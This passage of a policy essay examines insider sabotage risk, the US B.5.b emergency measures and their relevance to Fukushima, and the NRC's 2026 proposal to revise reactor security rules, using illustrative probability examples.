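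The 2006 proposal would have had designers do this work before a plant was built. They would have identified the target sets, tested possible security features against them, and judged whether each feature was practicable, including its effect on plant operations. The NRC gave the position and design of doors into equipment rooms as an example. The list also needs narrowing to what the assumed attacker could achieve, and the NRC's 2026 proposal uses the same idea in its term "achievable target set".

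Safety analysts may already have dropped some combinations of events as too improbable. The person at Doel deliberately left a drain valve open with a sign showing it closed, a combination that would be unlikely if the two were separate mistakes.

### A third pump against chance and against an insider

The probabilities are where safety and security part company. Suppose each of the two pumps fails to start once in 1,000 attempts, and 5% of those failures strike both pumps, for instance because the same faulty part is in each. (These numbers, and those for the insider below, are invented.) Leaving the water tank aside, the probability that chance disables both pumps is

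$$0.05\times 0.001+(0.95\times 0.001)^2\approx 0.000051$$

or about once in 20,000 occasions when the plant needs them. If the failures were fully independent, it would be once in a million. Nearly all the remaining risk comes from the shared causes.

Now suppose an insider sets out to disable the pumps and has a 0.9 probability of disabling each one. The probability that he disables both is $0.9\times0.9=0.81$. This multiplication also assumes independence, which is doubtful, since a guard who catches him at the first pump will keep him from the second. But the assumption matters little here, because with 0.9 for each pump, the probability of losing both must lie between 0.8 and 0.9, however the two attempts are related.

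The plant's owner might consider buying a third pump, and any one of the three would provide enough cooling on its own. The benefit depends on what kind of pump it is and who can get to it.

| Arrangement | All pumps lost by chance | All pumps lost once an insider tries |
|---|---|---|
| Two pumps of the same type | 0.000051 | 0.81 |
| Third pump of the same type | 0.000050 | 0.73 |
| Third pump of a different type, with no shared causes of failure | 0.00000005 | 0.73 |
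| Third pump of the same type, which the insider can disable only one time in ten | 0.000050 | 0.08 |

The second row assumes that the shared causes disable all three identical pumps. The third pump then barely reduces the risk from chance and reduces the risk from the insider only a little. A third pump of a different type cuts the risk from chance about a thousandfold, but barely changes the risk from an insider who can reach it and knows how it works. Restricting access to the third pump reduces the risk from the insider but barely changes the risk from chance. An engineer who reported only the middle column would recommend buying a different type of pump, which is the right choice if only accidents are considered.

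In all four rows, the minimal cut set is every pump in the plant. A security analysis can reuse that combination from the safety analysis, but not the figure of 0.000051, which applies only to pumps that nobody has tampered with.

The 0.000051 probability applies each time the plant needs its pumps, while the 0.81 applies only when an insider tries to disable them, so their ratio does not show that the insider is 16,000 times as dangerous. The insider would be the larger risk if he tried to disable the pumps on more than about one in 16,000 of the occasions when the plant needed them. Past incidents offer little help in estimating that rate. The Nautilus Institute found that insiders committed or assisted nearly all nuclear thefts and sabotage whose circumstances are known, though major incidents are rare. This is a good reason to worry more about insiders than outsiders, but it does not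 establish how often a plant's own workers will attack its cooling pumps. The saboteur at Doel is known only to have attacked a turbine.

### Measures against a mistake that may be deliberate

Safety analysts already look for people who can disable several components at once. A technician who misunderstands an instruction may set every pump wrongly in the same week, even if the pumps are in separate rooms. An insider can cause the same failures deliberately. He can also come back another day, choose a time when other equipment is out of service, and conceal his work, so the usual failure rates are a poor guide.

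Insider sabotage falls between accident and attack. Insiders have access like that of a colleague who makes an error, and their physical actions look similar, but they intend harm as an outside attacker does. An analysis that sorts events by cause before looking at the equipment may be unable to classify a valve that is open when it should be closed, since at that stage nobody knows why it is open. AI agents that already have access to the computers they might damage raise a similar difficulty.

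Many useful measures do not require an answer to that question. If different teams maintain the two pumps, one person's misunderstanding or malice is less likely to affect both. A test run after maintenance finds a pump that will not start, whether the cause is a mistake or sabotage. The checks on backup circuits that FANC ordered after Doel can find a wrong setting whoever made it. Automatic shutdown protected the reactor at Doel before anyone had identified a crime.

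The four eyes rule also works against both honest mistakes and sabotage, but less evenly. If the second worker notices half of what the first does wrong, the rule halves the honest mistakes. If a different colleague accompanies the insider to each of the two pumps, his probability of disabling each pump falls from 0.9 to 0.45, and his probability of disabling both falls from 0.81 to about 0.20. If the same colleague accompanies him to both, and either watches carefully both times or not at all, the probability of disabling both falls only to about 0.41. Either result is better than adding a third pump that he can reach as easily as the others.

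A saboteur, though, unlike a careless technician, can deliberately avoid being watched by choosing a tired or trusting partner, or by sending him to fetch a tool. Partners who have worked together for years may also sign for each other's checks without looking. The two-person rule protects best when the second person has his own task, such as reading the valve's position independently, and when managers change the pairs. It also needs an exception for emergencies, because an operator who finds a pump stopped while the reactor is heating up should not have to wait for a colleague.

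Other measures help mainly with one cause. Vetting may keep out a person with violent sympathies, but it does little to prevent a competent employee's mistakes, and the advisory groups note that security usually requires more vetting than safety does. Clearer labels prevent honest mistakes but may also help a saboteur find the right valve. Cameras can deter a saboteur and help the police afterwards, which they could not do at Doel. They will not stop the oil from draining unless someone is watching the screen.

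## A US counter-terrorism measure and the Fukushima accident

An automatic shutdown protects a reactor whether a fault is a mistake or sabotage. In 2002 the NRC applied a similar idea to much worse damage when it ordered US nuclear plants to prepare to keep their fuel cooled after a large fire or explosion had destroyed part of the site. In 2011 a tsunami left the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan without power or normal cooling, and people in both countries asked whether the American preparations would have helped.

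### Preparing to lose a large part of the plant

The NRC issued its order on 25 February 2002, five months after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The main worry behind the relevant part, section B.5.b, was that an airliner could be flown into a plant. According to *Items to be Considered in Terms of Prevention of Accidents*, a chapter of the July 2012 final report by the Japanese government's Investigation Committee, the work had three phases. Plants first prepared equipment and staff. They then found ways to maintain or restore cooling of their spent fuel pools, and finally did the same for the reactor core and containment.

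The equipment was fairly simple. According to Asahi Shimbun's January 2012 article *NISA kept U.S. plans for nuke plant failure to itself*, guidance from 2006 required portable batteries, containers of compressed air, written procedures for working vent valves and core cooling systems by hand, and operators trained to use them. Many reactor valves need electricity or compressed air to move. If the control room has lost both, a worker with a battery or an air bottle may still be able to open the right valve.

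Section B.5.b required planners to assume that a plant's defences had failed, imagine the damage, and work out what staff could still do with whatever was left. It did not require the plant to stop the aircraft. Target set analysis, by contrast, is used to assess whether guards can keep attackers away from vital equipment. Because B.5.b started from the damage, planners did not have to estimate how often hijackers would attack reactors or decide how many hijackers there would be.

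The NRC classed the details of section B.5.b as safeguards information, and the public learned only in June 2006 that the section existed. According to The Japan Times' *NRC briefed NISA on contingencies Tepco in dark* (2012), the guideline was kept secret for fear that it would help terrorists. In December 2006 the NRC approved the US industry's guidance on the second and third phases. That guidance became public in May 2011, two months after the Fukushima accident. The text of B.5.b was still secret when the Japanese inquiry reported.

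### What the NRC told Japan's regulator

Japan's regulator at the time was the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA). Its deputy director general, Shin Aoyama, visited the NRC in March 2006 and had a chance to learn about American work on aircraft impacts. Another senior official, Akira Fukushima, went with colleagues in May 2008. He told the Investigation Committee that the NRC had offered a briefing on condition that the visitors took no notes, made no recording and received no documents. NISA later asked for the meeting materials and the text of B.5.b, but the NRC refused.

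Accounts differ on whether NISA had anything in writing. A NISA official told The Japan Times that the Americans gave the agency no written material, but the inquiry found that in January 2007 NISA obtained the material shown at the 2006 meeting. It is also uncertain how much of B.5.b the briefings covered. Asahi Shimbun called them detailed briefings on the procedure, while the inquiry said they were about aircraft impact. The inquiry also warned that confidentiality had limited its investigation.

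The information did not reach the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which ran Fukushima Daiichi. The NISA official said that the NRC had barred the visitors from discussing the briefings with outsiders, including power companies, and that NISA had obeyed.

Secrecy explains only part of the failure. The NRC published a draft rule in the autumn of 2007 that revealed the purpose of B.5.b. The final rule of March 2009 listed 14 points for plants to address, including places to keep equipment ready, communications, training and measures for the spent fuel pool. Engineers in Tokyo could have read that list two years before the accident and asked what their own plants would need. They would not have had the detailed American guidance, but they could have taken simple steps without it, such as buying batteries.

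NISA did assess aircraft impacts in 2009. It spent 2010 reviewing what to do next, and in January 2011 it decided to move gradually towards regulation. In March 2011 it was arranging another meeting with the NRC. Officials told the Investigation Committee that they had thought terrorism less likely in Japan than in the United States, had been short of staff, and had wanted a system for handling confidential information before involving the operators.

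In June 2010 NISA also concluded that plant designs need not account for an aircraft crash, because the probability of one at each commercial plant was below its threshold of one in ten million. These probabilities cover only accidental crashes, although a deliberate crash could cause much the same damage and require much the same equipment afterwards.

Japan also divided responsibility for policy between its Nuclear Safety Commission, which dealt with safety, and its Atomic Energy Commission, which dealt with security. Shunsuke Kondo, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, said that nobody had passed the information to him and that NISA should have shared it with the people in charge of safety. If he is right about NISA, one part of the regulator did not share the information with another.

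The NISA official responsible for managing severe accidents said that since 1992 he and his colleagues had thought of accident management as improvising with equipment already on the site. They had not considered bringing in equipment from outside, and he saw the point of doing so only during the first two days at Fukushima.

Japanese accident management also had a gap unrelated to terrorism. It covered events that begin inside a plant, such as equipment failures, but not earthquakes or floods. The safety guide required a plant to withstand a total loss of alternating current for only about 30 minutes. When the IAEA circulated a draft guide in 2007 that included external events, Japanese officials noted the difference from their own practice but did not mention it in their comments to the agency.

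### Where the preparations might have helped

The earthquake struck at 14:46 on 11 March 2011. Reactors 1, 2 and 3 were running and shut down automatically. The shaking cut off grid power, and emergency diesel generators started. The tsunami peaked at 15:37. It flooded the generators, the seawater pumps and much of the wiring, according to NAIIC's *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (2012), from a separate inquiry set up by the Japanese parliament.

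Pumps generally need alternating current, while instruments and many control valves use direct current from batteries. TEPCO's procedures assumed that in a blackout the batteries would last ten hours at reactor 1 and eight at reactor 2. The water cut off both kinds of current at these two reactors straight away, but reactor 3 kept its direct current until the early hours of 13 March.

The three reactors therefore gave their operators very different amounts of time. The times of core damage below come from TEPCO's computer analysis.

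| Reactor | Cooling after the tsunami | Core damage began | Time since the tsunami |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A condenser that needed no pump, but whose valves had apparently closed | 18:50 on 11 March | About 3 hours |
| 3 | Steam-driven pumps, the last of which stopped at 02:42 on 13 March | 10:40 on 13 March | About 43 hours |
| 2 | A steam-driven pump, which staff found had stopped at 13:25 on 14 March | 19:20 on 14 March | About 76 hours |

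Reactor 1 is the hardest case for the claim that B.5.b would have prevented the accident. Its operators had about three hours to realise that the condenser was not working and either restart it or find another source of water. They had no working instruments, and TEPCO had given them neither a manual nor training for running the condenser in those conditions. A portable battery might have shown them the water level, and a worker who had practised the procedure might have checked the condenser sooner. But the US National Research Council warned in *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2014) that a plant that loses its batteries or wiring may not have time to install replacements, even if they are on site.

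Critics have concentrated on the delay in venting reactor 1. Venting releases steam from the containment before the pressure damages it, and makes it easier to get water into the reactor. The plant's director told staff to prepare for venting at 00:06 on 12 March, but they did not manage to open the valves until about 14:30, an hour before a hydrogen explosion wrecked the building. They worked by torchlight as radiation rose, using a manual with missing sections. Equipment prepared in advance could have saved hours. But core damage had begun more than five hours before the director's order, so faster venting could have limited the consequences but not prevented the damage.

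The case for B.5.b is stronger at reactors 2 and 3, where the steam-driven pumps gave staff a day or more to prepare. Their main alternative was to pump water in from fire engines. A fire engine cannot push water into a reactor at high pressure, so operators first have to let steam out. Releasing steam also removes water from the reactor, and the fuel will be uncovered and overheat unless replacement water arrives quickly. Operators therefore need power for the valves, a pump that is already connected, and knowledge of the order of the steps. The staff at Fukushima had no written guidance for such a loss of power and relied on car batteries for electricity.

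A pump achieves little without the other steps in the sequence, as events at reactor 3 showed. Fresh water injection began there at 09:25 on 13 March, over an hour before the estimated start of core damage, but the core was still damaged. The National Research Council concluded that the improvised water supplies did not cool the three reactors effectively because staff had so much difficulty lowering the pressure and venting. B.5.b was supposed to provide batteries, air bottles and rehearsals.

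Success at one reactor would also have helped the others. The explosion at reactor 1 interrupted work nearby, and hydrogen from reactor 3 flowed into reactor 4's building and exploded there. According to NAIIC's timeline, a mass discharge of radioactive material occurred at reactor 2 on 15 March, more than three days after the tsunami.

Equipment prepared in advance could still have failed in several ways. The tsunami carried off vehicles and heavy machinery, and would also have taken pumps and batteries if TEPCO had stored them on low ground. Debris blocked the roads, and missing manhole covers left holes in them. A plan for an aircraft crash might have assumed one badly damaged reactor, whereas Fukushima had several in trouble at once and too few staff.

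Equipment that did reach the plant was of limited use. A ten-year follow-up investigation from the International House of Japan (2026) found that supplies arrived late because the plant and the base outside it coordinated badly, and that plant staff could not operate what arrived. This is good evidence against only buying and storing pumps, but weaker evidence against B.5.b as a whole, which also required training.

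Several people with relevant knowledge thought the measure would have made a difference. Nils Diaz, a former NRC chairman, said in October 2011 that measures of this type would have dealt properly with the blackout and core cooling. A TEPCO official told Asahi Shimbun that a fully prepared company would not have had to start by discussing how to open the vent valves. Neither was neutral, since Diaz was praising the work of his old agency and the TEPCO official had reason to emphasise what the regulator had withheld.

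NAIIC was more cautious. It said that the accident "may have been preventable" if NISA had passed the measures on and TEPCO had adopted them. It also concluded that, given the poor training and preparation, nobody could change the course of events once all power was gone. The two statements are compatible because B.5.b was meant to improve that training and preparation. Of the two conditions, TEPCO's adoption of the measures is more doubtful. NAIIC found that the company had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all electricity but had taken no protective steps, so a briefing about terrorists might not have persuaded it to act either.

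B.5.b would probably have improved the chances of avoiding a meltdown at reactors 2 and 3 if TEPCO had taken it seriously and stored the equipment out of reach of the water. At reactor 1, B.5.b would have helped only with a very fast and well-practised response.

### From a secret order to a safety rule

B.5.b gradually moved out of the US security rules. When the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed in 2006 to turn its orders into regulations, it put B.5.b in an appendix on how plants respond to security emergencies. Commenters objected that the requirements did not specifically concern the security organisation, which does not normally decide how to get water into a reactor. The NRC (2009) agreed and placed the requirements among the general conditions of a reactor licence, as 10 CFR 50.54(hh)(2).

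The rule required plants to have strategies for maintaining or restoring core cooling, spent fuel pool cooling and containment. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) divided these strategies into firefighting, operations to limit fuel damage, and actions to reduce the release of radioactive material. Plants were to rely on readily available resources and identify where using others would be practicable. The NRC said that existing US plants already complied. It had published the requirement while the guidance on how to meet it stayed confidential, which deals with much of the conflict between openness and secrecy.

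The 2009 rule, however, applied only to the loss of large areas "due to explosions or fires" from an event beyond the design basis. It did not cover floods, which can disable every pump even if the walls remain standing.

In March 2012, after the Fukushima accident, the NRC ordered plants to prepare for an indefinite period without their permanent sources of electricity. The industry's response, known as FLEX, combined installed and portable equipment, with regional centres that could send more. A second order required better instruments for measuring the water level in spent fuel pools.

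The National Research Council welcomed this work but found gaps in it. Neither the order on electricity nor FLEX specifically required plants to protect their own batteries and wiring. The plan for one US plant, Peach Bottom, assumed that these would survive, although they had failed at Fukushima's reactors 1 and 2. The industry's guidance did call for some ability to run cooling, read instruments and lower the reactor's pressure without direct current. If the first attempt to cool the core failed and it began to melt, radiation might keep workers away from the places where they had to connect hoses and cables. The Council published its study while plants were still making these changes, so it could not judge the finished arrangements.

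In 2019 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission made the two post-Fukushima orders generally applicable through 10 CFR 50.155, a safety regulation on events beyond the design basis. The regulation also incorporated the earlier requirement about explosions and fires, which had begun as a counter-terrorism measure.

### Preparing for damage whatever its cause

The advantage of such preparations can be written down without knowing how often attacks happen. Let $d_c$ be the number of times a year that cause $c$ leaves a plant without power and normal cooling, and $e_c$ the probability that emergency equipment then saves the core. The expected number of cores saved each year is

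$$B=\sum_c d_c\,e_c$$

There is no reliable value of $d_c$ for attacks, but it cannot be negative. If the equipment is worth its cost for earthquakes and floods alone, attacks can only strengthen the case for it. Suppose, using invented figures, that natural events disable the plant once in 100,000 years and the equipment works six times out of ten. It then prevents core damage about once in 170,000 years, plus an unknown amount for attacks. The decision about the barrier that delays both attackers and firefighters is much harder, because whether the barrier does more good than harm depends on the unknown frequency of attacks.

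This argument could have mattered in Japan. NISA's officials gave B.5.b low priority because they thought a terrorist attack was unlikely. If they had asked which other events could leave a plant in the same condition, Japan's frequent earthquakes would have given them a reason to act regardless of the terrorist threat. But safety staff needed to see the measure to ask that question, and the secrecy around it made them less likely to see it.

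The cause still affects $e_c$. Pumps stored where a flood can reach them might work only one time in ten after a flood, which would reduce the benefit in the example to one core in a million years. During an attack, workers may have to wait for the guards to make the site safe before they can lay hoses, and an insider may already have drained the batteries. Analysts therefore need to test the same set of equipment against each cause separately, which they can do without deciding how likely each cause is.

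Emergency equipment can also create risks. A vent valve that staff can open by hand without power is useful in a blackout, but an insider can open it too, as somebody did with the oil drain valve at Doel. But backup power can help security. The National Research Council pointed out that the blackout at Fukushima disabled the plant's security monitoring as well as its cooling, which left it more exposed to intruders.

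An emergency plan can cover accidents from any cause and still assume too little damage. Japan's 1999 emergency law was meant to produce a fast response to a radioactive release, whatever its cause. But planners set the emergency zone at 8 to 10 kilometres around a plant because they assumed the containment would hold, and they did not consider several reactors failing together. In the 2011 Fukushima accident, about 150,000 people had to leave their homes, many of which were outside that zone.

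Accident and security analysts can share this part of their work more easily than most other parts, because they only need to agree on what may be broken and what would keep the fuel cool. But it covers only harm caused by damage to the plant, so it leaves out the theft of plutonium.

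## The US regulator's interface rule and its 2026 proposal

The 2009 rulemaking that moved B.5.b into the conditions of a reactor licence also added section 73.58 to the NRC's regulations. This section requires companies to check each change to a plant for conflicts between safety and security before making it. In June 2026 the NRC proposed to shorten this requirement and, in the same package, to judge security by some of the standards it uses for safety.

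### Checking each change for harm to the other side

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered plants to add patrols, guard posts and barriers and to restrict access. By the end of October 2004 it had approved the revised security plans. So much new security in three years was bound to interfere with running the reactors. The NRC identified the need for an interface rule while carrying out the orders, reviewing the plans, inspecting plants and evaluating mock attacks, according to its *Power Reactor Security Requirements* (2009).

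Some of the pressure for the rule came from a 2003 petition to the NRC by the Union of Concerned Scientists, a US advocacy group, and San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace. They wanted companies to evaluate whether each proposed change, test or experiment might make sabotage easier, and to get the NRC's approval first if it would weaken protection. The NRC granted part of the request. Section 73.58 requires companies to evaluate how safety changes could affect security and how security changes could affect safety, but it does not require them to get approval. A separate procedure covers changes that make the security plan itself less effective.

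The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's four-paragraph rule, *Safety/security interface requirements for nuclear power reactors* (2009), requires a company to "assess and manage the potential for adverse effects on safety and security", including effects on the site's emergency plan, before it changes the plant or its security. This covers planned and unplanned work, from maintenance to new duties for guards. If the company finds a possible conflict, it must tell the staff concerned and compensate for it, so that the plant still meets the NRC's requirements for both safety and security.

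In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, a security manager wants to put a locked steel gate across a corridor to delay attackers heading for the emergency pumps. In a blackout, operators use the same corridor to reach a valve that they have to open by hand within 20 minutes. The gate is a physical modification and restricts access, so section 73.58 applies before anyone installs it. A safety engineer times the job at 14 minutes, including the walk to the valve. Waiting for a guard to unlock the gate would add 8 minutes, so the valve would open 2 minutes too late, and during an attack the guard might not come at all.

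The company has to tell the people who depend on the corridor, such as the shift supervisors and the fire brigade. Together with the security manager, they might decide to keep a key in an alarmed box in the control room, which cuts the extra time to 1 minute. They might also add a bar that opens the gate from the inside, so that nobody is trapped, and rewrite the blackout procedure. The key and the new procedure are changes too, so somebody has to assess them. The box needs an alarm because the key gives an insider in the control room a way through the gate. Welders may block the corridor while they fit the gate, so the operators need another route to the valve for those days.

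This is a fairly pure example of coordinated analysis, since each specialist only has to know how the gate affects his own requirements, such as the 20 minutes for the valve. The drawback is that nobody has to look for the arrangement with the lowest overall risk. If two gate designs meet both sets of requirements, the company can choose the cheaper one even if the other would protect people better.

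### What the NRC wants to change

In May 2025 President Trump ordered an overhaul of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), including a revision of its reactor security rules to "reduce unnecessary burdens and be responsive to credible risks". The NRC (2026) published its proposal on 26 June 2026. Some of the thinking predates the order, since the NRC's *Alternative Physical Security Requirements for Advanced Reactors* (2024) had already proposed more flexible rules for new kinds of reactor.

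The security rule was apparently still a proposal in mid-November 2026. The public had until 27 July to comment. According to Mondaq's *Ordering The Reform Of The Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, the President's order gave the NRC 18 months to finish its new rules, a period that ends on 23 November. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports that in October the NRC finalized another rule, which lets applicants reuse test data from government reactor projects, and called it "the first major change to NRC reactor regulations" under the order. A rule on licensing hearings followed on 3 November, according to National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026). Section 73.58 remains in force until a final security rule takes effect.

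The proposal would keep the design basis threat, so plants would still have to defend against the same assumed attackers. It would change what the defenders have to achieve and how a company shows that they can achieve it. Plants that meet the current rules could continue as they are.

One proposed change may be mostly a matter of wording. Security rules now require companies to provide "high assurance" that their protection is adequate, while safety rules require "reasonable assurance". The NRC's commissioners decided in 2016 that the two are functionally equivalent, and that nobody should apply security rules as though they required zero risk. The proposal would therefore use "reasonable" for both. Neither phrase has a numerical definition, so nobody can calculate how much protection the change would remove, though it would remove none if the commissioners were right. The change could still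 matter in a dispute, because an inspector who wanted another barrier would have a weaker word to cite.

The interface duty would lose more of its content. The NRC would delete section 73.58 and keep only its central sentence, as a clause in the main rule on physical protection. The list of activities and the explicit duties to tell the staff concerned and to compensate would go. The NRC says this level of detail belongs in guidance. In the gate example, the company would still have to "assess and manage" the effect on the valve, and a sensible company would still tell the operators. But companies do not have to follow guidance, so an inspector who found that nobody had told the fire brigade would have a weaker basis for enforcement. Other clauses would partly make up for this by requiring companies to coordinate their security plans with other plans on the site and to include the interface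 in their security audits.

For new plants, the proposal would go further than section 73.58 by requiring designers to consider safety and security together and, where possible, solve security problems through the design itself, as the IAEA's safety group had advised in 2010. The NRC would also let cleared people view confidential security information over a network, under set controls. They currently have to use standalone computers, which the agency considers a significant burden for companies trying to design security in from the start.

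### A limit on dose instead of core damage

The most important change is to the harm that defenders must prevent. They must now protect against significant core damage and sabotage of spent fuel. Under the proposal, they would have to prevent a release from any source that would cause doses above the reference values in the NRC's safety rules. The limit is 25 rem (0.25 sieverts) for a person who spends any two hours at the edge of the plant's exclusion area, and for a person who stays at the outer edge of the surrounding low-population zone while the whole radioactive cloud passes. The NRC set this value to judge reactor designs and does not regard it as an acceptable dose for the public.

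The IAEA's 2024 experts had said a state could adopt this kind of common threshold. It could raise or lower protection, depending on what the attackers damage.

| Result of an attack | Under the present objective | Under the proposed objective |
|---|---|---|
| The core melts but the containment keeps the dose outside low | The defence has failed | The defence has succeeded |
| Damaged spent fuel gives people nearby more than 25 rem | The defence has failed | The defence has failed |
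| Radioactive material stored elsewhere gives them more than 25 rem | Not specifically covered | The defence has failed |
| The turbine is wrecked and nothing escapes, as at Doel | The defence has succeeded | The defence has succeeded |

Edwin Lyman, director of nuclear power safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, objects to the proposed limit in the table's top row. In the group's *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026), he says the NRC would be accepting terrorist attacks with worse consequences than the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The dose figures support his claim about the limit. About half the core melted at Three Mile Island, but the containment held, and the highest dose at the site boundary is usually estimated at below 0.1 rem. An attack could cause 250 times that dose without exceeding the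 proposed limit.

"Accepting" is a little strong, since a planning limit does not make the event welcome. But a company could plan its defences on the basis that the assumed attackers might melt the core, which it cannot do now. The NRC replies that existing plants would meet the new objective by continuing to prevent core damage. That is true of plants that choose to continue, but the proposal would also let existing plants adopt the new objective and spend less.

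The effect on target sets shows what they might save. In the earlier example of two pumps and a water tank, attackers could stop the cooling by disabling both pumps ($AB$) or the tank ($W$). Let $C$ stand for the loss of the containment. If the attackers now have to cause a large release as well, the target sets become

$$T'=C(AB+W)=ABC+WC$$

Every target set now includes the containment, $C$. A company could in principle concentrate its guards there and give up the pumps and the tank, because attackers could not complete a target set without $C$.

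This works only if the containment survives a melted core. If pressure or hydrogen is likely to break it open, as the staff at Fukushima feared when they tried to vent reactor 1, the attackers do not need to damage it themselves. The target sets then shrink back to $AB$ and $W$. The number of guards a plant needs would then depend on a safety analyst's judgement about severe accidents.

That judgement may not hold during an attack. Suppose, using invented figures, that accident analysts find that the containment holds in nine out of ten meltdowns. A company that used to limit the assumed attackers' chance of melting the core to 5% could let it rise to 50% and still calculate a 5% chance of a large release. If attackers who control the site can open the containment half the time, the real chance is 25%. A common limit on harm in an AI licence would have the same problem, because a protection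 that usually contains an accident may do much less against someone trying to defeat it.

Besides applying the dose limit, safety regulators look at core damage frequency and require cooling systems to work after a single failure. If security regulation adopts the dose limit without the requirements that come before it, the two fields will share a criterion, but security will have fewer layers of requirements than safety.

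The best argument for the change is that a dose limit applies to any reactor design, whereas a duty to prevent core damage may make little sense for new reactors that have no conventional core. But the NRC already has a flexible security rule for advanced reactors, section 73.100, and the proposal would open it to more applicants. The agency asked the public whether, given this alternative, changing the objective in the main rule would benefit future plants. If it would not, the change matters mainly to existing reactors, where "core damage" has a clear meaning.

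A shared criterion also makes security standards depend on later decisions about safety. The Daily Record's *US nuclear power regulator proposes changing rule protecting people from radiation* (2026) describes a separate proposal to drop the principle that radiation doses should be as low as reasonably achievable. The 25 rem value does not come from that principle, but the proposal shows that safety standards can change. If the NRC raised the reference values because of new evidence about accidents, it would also lower the standard for defending plants against attack, perhaps without considering attackers.

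### Attacks that staff could still undo

The proposal would let companies shorten their lists of target sets by considering what an attack could achieve. An "achievable target set" must meet three conditions. The assumed attackers must be able to disable everything in it. Once the attackers can no longer interfere, staff must be unable to repair the situation before the release exceeds the dose limit. The loss of the set must lead irreversibly to a dose above that limit.

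The condition about repair is a race against time. Let $t_s$ be the time from the start of the attack until the site is secure, $t_m$ the time staff then need to restore cooling, and $t_r$ the time from the start of the attack until the release exceeds the limit. Staff can prevent the release if

$$t_s+t_m<t_r$$

Suppose the site is secure after 4 hours and connecting a portable pump takes another 2. At a large reactor where the release would exceed the limit after 5 hours, the target set is achievable and the company has to defend it. At a small reactor that heats up slowly and gives staff 48 hours, the target set is not achievable. Here the safety analysis helps security planners by estimating how long staff have to act, and designers have an incentive to build reactors that give staff more time.

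However, the 48 hours come from an accident analysis, and attackers may be able to damage whatever makes the reactor heat up slowly. They can also try to prolong $t_s$. The proposal deals with part of this by limiting which preventive operator actions a company may count when it identifies target sets. An action counts only if there is enough time to do it, conditions are tolerable, attackers cannot interfere, and the company has the equipment ready, written procedures and trained staff. The analysis must also not assume that the guards defeat the attackers, although it may count the delay they cause. These limits resemble the lessons of Fukushima, where equipment arrived that staff could not use.

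A company's next steps depend on the result. If achievable target sets exist, it needs a full physical protection programme. If none exist because staff or guards would intervene, it still needs a programme, but can limit it to ensuring those people can do their jobs during an attack. If none exist even without any human action or detection equipment, the plant is exempt from the rest of the main security rule, but the company still has to protect its computers and follow simpler vetting rules that don't require psychological assessments.

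Read literally, this exemption would also free a plant from the shortened interface duty, because that duty would be part of the same rule. An exempt plant has few security measures that could cause conflicts. But a later modification could create an achievable target set where there was none, for instance by blocking the flow of air that cools the reactor, so a duty to check every change would be particularly useful there. Some plants would have a similar duty under separate rules about their fuel, and the NRC could extend the duty to the others by putting the clause outside this rule.

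Probabilistic assessment is also becoming more important for security at new plants. Campbell (2026), in *Navigating Nuclear*, reports that it is central to security planning under the new licensing route for advanced reactors, which the NRC approved in March 2026, whereas it mostly complements other methods under the older routes. It can help analysts work out what a damaged reactor would do and how quickly, but not how often attacks will happen.

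### Fewer guards, fewer drills and the savings

Current rules require at least ten armed responders at a plant. The proposal would let each company determine how many it needs, and some could rely entirely on police or other outside armed responders. Lyman argues that local police are a poor substitute because they have other calls to answer and may lack the training and resources to fight modern terrorists.

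His description leaves out the conditions. A company that wanted to rely entirely on outside responders would first need the NRC's approval. It would have to show that its barriers delay attackers long enough for help to arrive, include the police in its performance tests, and plan for days when they are unavailable. His worry is still partly justified. The company can offer the police training, but the NRC's training rules for guards would not apply to them, and the NRC has no authority over a police chief who is dealing with an emergency elsewhere.

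The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes the package as a move from prescriptive rules to performance-based ones. In the agency's *NRC Proposes Major Modernization of Nuclear Security Requirements* (2026), its chairman, Ho Nieh, says the existing rules reflect "the threats and technologies of the past". One good example is the rule that sets a minimum level of lighting, although modern sensors may detect an intruder better than a guard can under a lamp. It is reasonable to require companies to detect intruders and let them choose how, if somebody then tests whether their methods work.

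But the NRC also proposes less testing. Tactical drills would fall from four a year to two. Each guard would take part in a full mock attack once every three years instead of every year, although each plant would still hold at least one mock attack a year. The agency reasons that existing plants have mature training programmes with a good record. New plants have no such record, and the NRC asked for comments on whether the relaxation should apply to them.

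The NRC is separately changing the mock attacks it runs itself. According to Habertürk's *ABD'de nükleer santrallerde komando tarzı güvenlik tatbikatları kaldırılıyor*, these began in 1991, and after 2001 Congress required one at each plant every three years. The NRC will run them until 2028, and then the plants will stage them under its supervision. Lyman compared the future exercises to professional wrestling. The NRC answered that they will be for training, with no pass or fail, and that this greatly reduces the conflict of interest. That would make them better training for guards but weaker evidence that a plant meets a performance standard.

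The NRC estimates that the whole package would save $561 million to $1.01 billion over 30 years, depending on the discount rate, or about $45 million to $52 million a year. Nearly all of the savings would go to the industry. Some would come from relaxing rules on drug testing and fatigue rather than physical security. Those changes would save about 42,000 hours of paperwork a year, compared with about 26,000 for the changes to physical protection.

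The savings have to be weighed against any added risk. Suppose a successful attack would do $100 billion of damage (an invented figure). Savings of $45 million a year would then outweigh the added risk only if it came to less than one extra successful attack in about 2,200 years across all US plants together, a change too small to measure. Someone who thinks the present rules are full of useless detail will expect the added risk to be far below that level, while someone who thinks guards deter attackers may expect it to be above.

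On the eve of the 25th anniversary of the 11 September attacks, Lyman (2026), in *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001*, accused the agency of returning to its approach before the attacks. The comparison is imperfect, because the rules then assumed attackers who were too few and too weak, while the NRC's proposal would keep the current assumptions about attackers but allow them to do more damage before the defence counts as having failed. Lyman welcomed the package's stricter protection for certain reactor fuels, including uranium enriched further than usual, which terrorists might steal to make a weapon.

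### Security inside the safety office

In 2026 the NRC also closed its Office of Nuclear Security and Incident Response, which it had created after the 2001 attacks, and moved security programmes into the office that regulates reactor safety. The contacts listed in the rules reflect this change. In 2009 the agency listed one in the security office and one in the reactor office, while the 2026 proposal lists contacts in the reactor office and the office for nuclear materials.

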